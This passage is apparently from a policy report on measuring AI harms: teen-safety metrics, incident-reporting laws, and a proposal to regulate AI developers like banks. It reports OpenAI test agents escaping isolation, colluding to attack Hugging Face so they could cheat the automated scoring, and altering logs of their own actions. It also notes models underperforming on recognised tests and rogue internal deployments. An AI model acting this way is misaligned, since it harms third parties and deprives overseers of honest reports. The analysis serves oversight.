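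In its first report on teenage users, in October 2026, OpenAI wrote that nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026)). Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so without a comparison group that saw no reminder, this figure doesn't show that the reminders work.

On the same day, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert had arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough. Tests this small can reveal a fault, but only OpenAI could calculate how often alerts fail for real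 families.

OpenAI gave no denominator for its 200 referrals to law enforcement and no figures for earlier quarters. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular metrics. In November 2026 it announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If OpenAI allows it, they could check a detector's error rates.

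Governments are starting to ask for data too. Several American states subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety in June 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026). As passed in 2025, the law requires them to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will rise if more users are in crisis, but also if the chatbot gets better at recognising them or gains users.

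### Whether ChatGPT causes the crises

Even a perfectly measured rate among users would not show how many crises ChatGPT caused. In US government surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any service with 800 million users will include many people in distress, and some of them turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. If a chatbot became better at supporting these people, it might attract more of them, which would raise its rate of crisis conversations.

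Studies of individual cases, by contrast, can suggest how harm happens but not how often. Mills Rodrigo describes research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, which found that a person may start a delusion while the chatbot keeps it going. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users and people close to them. Earlier mental illness came up in 32% of the accounts and earlier psychosis in 6%, so people without a known illness may also be at risk. But the accounts were volunteered, about half were second-hand, and some may have left out an earlier illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* avoids the popular term "AI psychosis" in its clinical discussion because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause psychosis.

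Surveys are also inconclusive. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a link between how children use chatbots and their mental health, but unhappiness may itself affect how children use chatbots.

OpenAI has better evidence available. For a few days in April 2025, hundreds of millions of people used a more sycophantic model, which the company then withdrew. OpenAI could run the same detector on conversations from before, during and after that period to see whether signs of mania or delusion rose and fell with the update. Five days is probably too short for most delusions to develop, so finding no change would not prove much. When OpenAI releases a new safeguard, it could run a stronger test by giving the safeguard to a random half of users first and comparing how the two halves fare over several months. The difference would measure the safeguard's effect,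 regardless of how many users were already unwell.

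## Incident reports: counting harms without knowing the amount of use

OpenAI's figures on users in crisis are unusual because they are rates. Most evidence of harm from AI comes from reports of individual incidents, such as a system injuring a person, breaking into a network or deceiving its developer. New laws in Europe and the United States require companies to file such reports. Officials could add them up to get an aggregate indicator, but to interpret the total they would need to know how much people use AI and how many incidents go unreported.

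### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring. It will have little effect until the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act already requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice sets the deadlines. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

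| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | AI Office |
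| California, SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour reports, as in California |

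None of these rules sets a number of incidents at which anyone must act. Even finding the total would be difficult in Europe. Under the Commission's draft guidance, companies in sectors with equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure, would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 and would report everything else to their usual regulator, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but anyone compiling an EU total would need figures from authorities in 27 countries and from sector regulators with their own definitions.

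The two American laws share a strict definition of a "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds costing $10 million each would total $10 billion, but none would count as catastrophic. Companies must report an incident without injury or damage only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

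New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days and starts earlier. The 72 hours begin once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred (from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident.

In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the emergency office a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the state office will have to agree to one, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither law prescribes a common measure of risk, so officials can't add the summaries together.

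From January 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. An incident that happens just after the first report may not appear until January 2028. The public can't obtain individual reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office can pass reports to other parts of government, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a model. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028.

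A first report with no incidents will be weak evidence of safety. If reportable incidents happen independently, at an average of one a year, about 37% of years (e^−1) will have none. Companies could also be failing to report incidents that did happen. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

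### The attack on Hugging Face

California's law had its first big test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and on 8 July it started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which two METR staff members wrote with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat.

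The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A test of a single agent could have measured its hacking skill, but not whether it would join other agents in an attack.

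The number of agents also matters. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would set up a channel to the others. If a developer tests 100 agents one at a time, the chance of seeing this is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. If it runs 30,000 agents together, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. One may be enough, because the others can then use its channel.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it by itself, according to KQED, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Even if New York's 72-hour deadline had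 been in force, the 72 hours would probably have started about a week after the peak, because the start depends on what the developer knows.

An official from California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained why it might not. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and it would be hard to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. It was also not publicly known at the time whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

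Wijk and colleagues partly answered that on 26 August, 16 days after the state gave its view. Agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small alterations. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scoring rather than people, so the attack might still fall outside the law. But Arnold and Llerena reasonably object that the law makes companies settle such questions before they report, even though reports are meant to help answer them.

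A report might not have revealed much. Under SB 53, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Early accounts of the attack mentioned one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A company may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

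The public knows the scale of the attack because OpenAI let investigators in on terms it set. The investigators spent six days at the company and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover the company's response or the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins that did not trigger the law either.

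### Public databases and the missing denominator

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit an entry. Most submissions are links to news stories, and editors group the stories about one event into a single incident. The OECD's monitor uses AI to pick out incidents and hazards from the world's news, and it finds far more, typically hundreds a month. Both depend on what journalists cover, so they are more likely to record a driverless taxi crash than an algorithm's wrongful rejection of a loan applicant, who may never learn of the error.

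Stanford University's AI Index reported 362 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024. Between December 2024 and October 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million to 800 million, so by this crude measure, incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about 40%. However, ChatGPT's users are the wrong denominator for much of the database, which also includes incidents involving self-driving cars, face recognition and fraud with faked videos, whose victims may never have used AI. The count also ignores the size of each incident. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, would normally count as one incident, as would one chatbot's harmful answer to one person.

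The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported.

This table uses invented figures. In every row after the first, the number of reports has doubled.

| What changes | Tasks done by AI (millions) | Harms per million tasks | Total harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
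| AI becomes more harmful | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Use doubles | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Reporting doubles | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Use triples, AI becomes safer | 300 | 67 | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Use triples, reporting halves | 300 | 133 | 40,000 | 5% | 2,000 |

Suppose incident reports double while AI use triples, so the number of reports per task falls by a third. If people still report the same share of harms, harm per task has also fallen by a third, though total harm has doubled. If they now report only half as large a share, harm per task has risen by a third and total harm has quadrupled.

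A regulator who wants to limit total harm therefore needs to know what share of harms are reported, but not necessarily the amount of use. To judge whether a product or a safeguard is getting better, the regulator needs to know both.

Aviation has counts of both harms and use. Airlines and air traffic controllers record every commercial flight, and a serious accident is almost impossible to hide. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 46 accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 1.13 per million flights. The choice of denominator still matters. Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so counting accidents per flight hour makes a long-haul airline look safer than a short-haul airline whose take-offs and landings are equally safe.

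A sensible denominator might be the number of conversations for chatbots and the number of hours worked for agents. Developers already hold much of this data because they charge many customers by the token. California could ask for it in the quarterly summaries, along with the number of agents each company runs internally. Companies would probably object that such figures reveal their business plans, but the summaries are confidential, and rough ranges would be enough for most purposes.

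Dividing the number of harms by the amount of use works best when harm grows in proportion to use. Harm may grow faster than use when AI agents can recruit one another, since ten times as many agents can form about a hundred times as many pairs. Officials would then need to know how many agents run at once and whether they can communicate, in addition to the total hours they run.

The share of incidents that are reported is harder to find, but two separate lists of incidents can give an estimate. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year and members of the public report 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The public's list then contains 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there were 30 / 0.3 = 100 in total, of which 42 are on neither list. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have missed. It tends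 to underestimate the total, because spectacular incidents are likely to be on both lists. California and New York provide for reports from the public, so they could try this method, but their definition of an incident is so narrow that they may have too few reports.

### Near misses and the first catastrophe

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots can report near misses. The aviation regulator generally does not fine pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate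 how often problems occur, because reporting is voluntary. The system has still led to many fixes, since a single report can reveal a confusing chart or a faulty part.

AI incidents can be useful in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face caused only limited damage. Afterward, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test environments and its monitoring of agents, according to Forlini.

Counting near misses might give warning of a first irreversible event, which counting completed harms cannot do. If each escape of a model from a test environment had a 1 in 200 chance of ending in catastrophe, a government that acted after the fifth escape would accept about a 2.5% chance that the catastrophe had already happened (1 − 0.995^5), and one that waited for the twentieth would accept about 10%. Nobody knows the real odds, and near misses give warning only of catastrophes that begin in a similar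 way. A long record of escapes would reveal little about whether someone will use a model to build a biological weapon.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to adjust the reporting rules as they learn. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic logs of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California needs to ensure it gets enough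 information on serious incidents.

Wider reporting takes time, which is scarcest during an emergency, when the people who would write the report are busy stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full account later, with periodic reports for less urgent events. Too many trivial reports could also bury the important ones, so a small state office would need staff who can sort them.

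Confidentiality is harder to resolve. A detailed report may reveal trade secrets or a security hole that others could exploit. But if the details stay in one state office, other developers can't learn from them, just as most pilots in 1974 had not heard about the dangerous approach to Washington. Arnold and Llerena propose letting governments share reports with other agencies and allies under confidentiality agreements, and warn vulnerable companies directly. A proposal to regulate AI developers as a sector includes a central clearinghouse for reports.

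A duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems, which is the objection most relevant to an aggregate indicator. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments find, it can report less by carrying out fewer or weaker ones. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments, and would let companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form. A trigger based on the number of reports would make the problem worse, because each report would bring the whole industry closer to a restriction.

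Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer whose agent escaped from a test environment and harmed nobody. It would be much harder to justify for the attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim.

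## A proposal to regulate AI developers as a sector, like banks

California's emergency office collects reports of AI incidents but has no power to halt a model, and nobody has to act when several companies report similar problems. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes an American system to fill both gaps. It would pass each report to specialists who have already planned a response and tighten controls on all the leading developers when AI is advancing unusually fast. "Macro-prudential" is the banking term for rules that protect the financial system as a whole, such as the countercyclical buffer.

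Pranav Mehta, of the AI safety programme MATS, presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. The proposal covers only AI that developers use inside their own companies, for research, testing and production. The most capable models often appear there first, and few laws apply to them at that stage. The EU's AI Act, for example, largely excludes tools that companies never intend to put on the market. Mehta would extend the system to released products later.

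### From finder to defender

The reporting system adapts *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a 2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The memo summarises a longer report by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024). It distinguishes finders, who discover a dangerous ability, from defenders, who can respond to it, and puts a government coordinator between them. In its example, a company finds that its new model can discover and exploit security flaws in simulated computer systems. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the finding and arranges for the operators of power grids and similar systems to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

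In Mehta's version, finders include developers' own test teams, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as the theft of a model, and failures of safety training such as hidden backdoors. Each report would describe the evidence, where the company uses the model and the state of its security, and would give the model's scores on three measures.

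The coordinator would sort reports by severity and look for signs of the same problem at other developers. It would then send each report to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. These groups would have plans ready, such as cutting a model off from the network or revoking access to it, and would refer extreme cases to the National Security Council. Developers' staff could serve on the groups in rotation but would have to withdraw from cases involving their own employer.

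Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, receive the reports and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate them. Neither can require companies to report incidents, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. FAS estimated that a coordinator handling 100 to 1,000 reports a year would cost $8 million annually, a small sum for the government. The lag is harder to estimate, since Mehta would time the responses in exercises but sets no deadline for any step.

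The United States has since created something similar for software flaws. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) directed the Treasury to form a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported its launch in July. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government had oversold it but that it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. The clearinghouse doesn't cover how AI agents behave inside the companies that build them.

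### Three measures of a model

Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computation used to train the model, adjusted for its effectiveness. A, for autonomy, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the sector so far, with unrestricted tools, long-running tasks and broad network access. R, for reach, also runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many users and other systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a powerful model with no connection to anything would score zero. A developer can connect such a model quickly, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for very capable models.

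Weighted red-team hours measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

weighted hours = Σ h × ι × α

For each group of testers, h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is a weight for independence from the developer, and α is a weight for access. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions, or 0.4 if they can send more than ordinary users can.

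The Alignment Robustness Score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and shows restraint with its tools under pressure. Mehta provides a standing set of tests for it but no formula, which makes it the easiest of the three for a model to manipulate. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform in tests they recognise, and a model that recognised these tests could behave well in all of them and score near 1.

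A developer whose model has a high compute-at-risk, few weighted hours or a low robustness score would have to provide a larger "buffer". This would consist of further testing, audits and restrictions on the model's use, instead of the capital that a bank holds.

### The worked example

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary research agent, Model X. About 400 researchers at one large developer use it, and it writes code into an automated pipeline that feeds the company's products.

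| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10^26 operations | – | The developer disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 | Broad tools, memory and long tasks, but no right to release code by itself |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 | Internal users only, but other systems use its code |

The best estimates give

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The coordinator would use the upper end of each range instead, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information:

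3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25.

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it only if the cautious figure is used. Mehta blames this on the developer's partial disclosure of the agent's tools. But even if full disclosure had shown autonomy to be exactly 0.70, the upper value for reach would still have given 5.25 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. To avoid the strictest tier, the developer would also have to reduce the uncertainty about what depends on the agent's code, and it may not fully know that itself.

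Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The 1,680 raw hours count as only 588, and the top tier requires at least 1,000. To make up the missing 412, the developer would need about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or 412 from the institute if the institute had full access. The formula therefore gives developers a good reason to open their models to outsiders.

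Model X's robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions. All three results are unfavourable, so the developer must restrict the agent's network access to an approved list and stop it writing to the pipeline until an independent audit. The developer also may not give the agent more users or tools. Outside experts must evaluate the model before the coordinator reconsiders its tier, which adds to its weighted hours.

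Disconnecting the pipeline, one of these controls, also changes the measurement. If it cuts the upper estimate of reach to 0.10, the cautious figure falls to about 2.6 × 10^25, well outside the top tier. Reconnecting the pipeline would return the model to that tier. The coordinator would therefore have to score the agent as the developer wants to use it. Otherwise, the lower score produced by the restriction could be used to argue for lifting it.

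All the thresholds are illustrative, and the access weights are placeholders. The paper contains no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that models with higher compute-at-risk do more harm, or that 1,000 weighted hours are enough.

### The surge index and the stricter tier

The measures become sector-wide in two ways. Mehta would designate some developers as Systemically Important AI Institutions, modelled on the rule that makes the largest international banks hold extra capital. A developer would qualify because of its models' abilities, its share of computing power or how many others depend on it, though the paper gives no numbers for these criteria. The requirements on it would grow with its whole footprint, and small projects would face little paperwork.

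The banking version has had modest effects on banks' behaviour. In *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Migueis and Peirce found limited evidence that large banks managed their activities to avoid a higher surcharge. The surcharge still gives a bank more capital to absorb losses. Likewise, a stricter tier might make AI developers test more without reducing everyone else's dependence on them.

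The other sector-wide part, the Capability Surge Index, is an aggregate indicator. It tracks how fast the combined compute-at-risk of the designated developers' leading models has grown over weeks to a few quarters. It also includes two faster-moving inputs, which are models that cross danger thresholds declared in advance and the rate of improvement on standard tests for AI agents. Mehta does not say how to combine the three inputs or what value should count as a surge.

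The coordinator would have guided discretion, as central banks do with the credit gap. It would normally tighten controls during surges and relax them in calmer periods. A single model that crossed a danger threshold could also face tighter controls immediately. Mehta argues that rules which visibly relax are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

But the index measures only how fast total compute-at-risk is growing. If the total reached a record and stayed there, the growth rate would fall to zero, and the coordinator would have a reason to relax controls while the sector was at its most dangerous. The requirements for individual models would still provide some protection, but a government worried about the total would need to track it as well as its growth rate.

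### When every developer grows at once

Scoring autonomy and reach relative to the sector's leader creates a more serious problem. Suppose three developers each have one model, and the models have equal compute and autonomy but are connected to different numbers of other systems.

| | Systems reached by A, B and C | Total reached | Reach scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200, 100, 100 | 400 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
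| All three double | 400, 200, 200 | 800 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Only A doubles | 400, 100, 100 | 600 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |

If all three double their reach, combined compute-at-risk doesn't change. If only the leader does, combined compute-at-risk falls by a quarter, and the sector would look less risky to the coordinator even though the models reach 50% more systems.

Mehta considers this rescaling appropriate because the scale changes as the sector does. Rescaling helps in deciding which of today's models need the most attention, but it cannot show whether today's models as a group need more attention than last year's.

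The danger thresholds partly solve this problem because they stay fixed once the developers and the coordinator set them. If every model became able to break into a well-defended network, the index would reflect this even if the relative scores did not change. The tests for agents should also detect growing autonomy, at least for a while, but progress on a test appears to slow as scores approach 100%. A model that improves from 70% to 90% and then to 97% gains 20 points and then 7, though it eliminates about two thirds of its remaining failures each time.

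None of the index's three inputs measures reach, the number of systems that models are connected to. If every developer connected its existing models to twice as many systems, with no change in what the models could do, all three inputs would stay the same. The coordinator might learn of the change from the reports and use its discretion to respond, but it could not cite the index to justify its decision.

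American bank regulators face a similar choice between relative and fixed measures. The Federal Reserve gives each of the largest banks one score that compares it with banks worldwide and another that uses fixed multipliers. *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) reports that from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined relative scores of the eight largest American banks fell by 3%, while their fixed scores rose by 18%. A regulator who looked only at the relative scores would have missed that increase.

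The Federal Reserve trusts the relative scores more. It argues that systemic risk is inherently relative, and that fixed scores rise with inflation and ordinary growth even when a bank becomes no more important to the economy. In March 2026 it proposed cutting the fixed multipliers by a sixth and adjusting them each year for GDP growth. The rule was still not final on 1 December, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on it. By then, the gap between American surcharges and those under the Basel rules was the widest on record (Walker 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

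The GDP adjustment would suit AI better than Mehta's scale. It compares banks with the economy that would have to bear their failure, and the economy doesn't grow just because banks do. If the reach of AI doubled in a year while GDP grew by 5%, a GDP-adjusted score would rise by about 90%. Mehta could keep the relative scores for ranking models and use a GDP-adjusted score for the index.

### Weaknesses that developers share

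Adding up compute-at-risk also can't show whether the models would fail together. Ten models with unrelated faults and ten with the same fault can have the same total. Mehta's main example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. If one works on a developer's internal agent, it may also work on other developers' similar agents before any developer has finished its review.

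Banks are connected through loans to one another and through owning the same assets. Mehta lists several equivalents for AI developers:

- similar model designs, or models built from the same earlier version
- overlapping training data
- the same cloud companies
- the same tests and software for running agents
- the same outside tools
- staff who move between companies

The risk from a shared test is easy to overlook. If every developer relies on the same evaluation and it misses a dangerous ability, they will all miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the ability is absent.

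The coordinator would treat it as a warning if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more developers within a reporting period, or if several developers crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. No single company could see either pattern. But the jailbreak rule needs a baseline for how often this would happen by chance. Suppose there are five developers and 20 kinds of jailbreak, and each kind has an independent 10% chance of working at each developer in a given month. Any one kind then has an 8% chance of working at two or more developers, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The alarm would go off in about four months out of five, even though the developers shared no weakness. A rule that required four developers would almost never go off by chance, but it would delay the warning until nearly the whole sector was exposed.

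Mehta concedes that banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure connections between banks, and that nobody yet has the corresponding measurements for AI. A pilot by METR suggests that some of the data is obtainable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). The four companies took part voluntarily, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could have stayed out.

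### Where the banking analogy fails

Mehta names four limits of the comparison. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus capital, so an auditor can check its balance sheet, but there is no such identity for a model's abilities. Investors and other banks constantly reprice a bank's risk, and a falling share price or rising borrowing costs can alert a regulator, but no market prices the danger of an AI developer's models. AI also changes over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so officials have less time to think. Finally, a central bank can lend without limit if banks' buffers prove too small, but nobody could do anything comparable once a misaligned system had spread.

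Another difference is that bank capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, even a pandemic, while an audit or a network restriction on AI helps only against the failures it was designed for. Regulators also release bank capital buffers in a crisis, but relaxing the controls on AI then would make the crisis worse.

Mehta also considers a harsher critic, who would object that the measures are estimates built on estimates, that the sector may move too fast for supervisors, and that the agency meant to run the system currently has little desire to enforce anything. The ratios and tiers would then make AI look well regulated without making it safer. Mehta replies that he is borrowing the function of the banking rules rather than their form, and that a pilot would calibrate the measures and could prove them wrong.

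That is a reasonable defence of running a pilot. The one he plans consists of exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, in scenarios such as an insider stealing a model or several developers advancing at once. The organisers would record how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports, how long a breach lasted and whether companies adopted the fixes. These results could show that the reporting system works, but they would provide little evidence on whether compute-at-risk predicts harm. Economists could test the credit gap against dozens of past banking crises, but there is no such record for AI. The reporting system seems worth trying by itself, since a coordinator can act on a stolen model without knowing its score.

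### Gaming and abuse by the state

Banks have often used their own models to make their assets look less risky. The latest Basel rules therefore require a bank to count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's own model gives £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and would have developers publish their own figure beside the standard one. Outside auditors could check the scores, and developers that misreported them would face penalties.

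Measuring indicators over a period rather than on one day makes last-minute adjustments less useful. The Federal Reserve wants to do this for several of its own indicators, to discourage banks from temporarily shrinking them at the end of the year. For red-team hours, Mehta would discount time that testers spend on attacks others have already exhausted. Developers could still split their systems. If the developer divided Model X into two agents with half the reach each, both would fall to about 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier. Requirements based on the developer's whole footprint would catch some of this splitting.

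Mehta warns that the coordinator could be a danger too, because a government could use safety reports to spy on developers' progress, force them to build backdoors or punish companies it dislikes. He proposes limiting what the state may do with the data, penalizing violations, and keeping model weights and users' data out of the reports. A board with members from developers and civil society would oversee the coordinator. Courts could review its main decisions, and the system would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

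This worry became concrete on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models after the government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and on a rule that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for particular exports (Mayer Brown, 2026). The bureau's head later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The models returned after about two weeks (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

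The government cited security concerns, and the episode does not prove that it abused its powers. But Mehta would have the reports go to the same bureau, and a developer that had watched the episode might hesitate to tell it about a dangerous ability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) also reports that the government has completed a framework for advanced models but has not published it. An oversight board would find it difficult to work without access to that framework.

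Most of Mehta's protections require legislation. He wants them in place from the start of the pilot, but a voluntary pilot can't create penalties for officials or give courts new powers, so developers would have to hand over their data before the strongest safeguards existed. FAS discusses other possible coordinators, including NIST, which is not a regulator, and an independent body at an organisation such as MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Companies might speak more freely to either, but it would have to ask another agency to impose any restriction.

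## Benefits that switch on when job losses reach a set level

Most proposals for dealing with job losses would measure the labour market and pay the people affected, whereas Mehta's system would measure AI models and restrict the companies that build them. A government could adopt these job-loss proposals without knowing how any model works, but it would still have to choose the level of job losses at which payments start.

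### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

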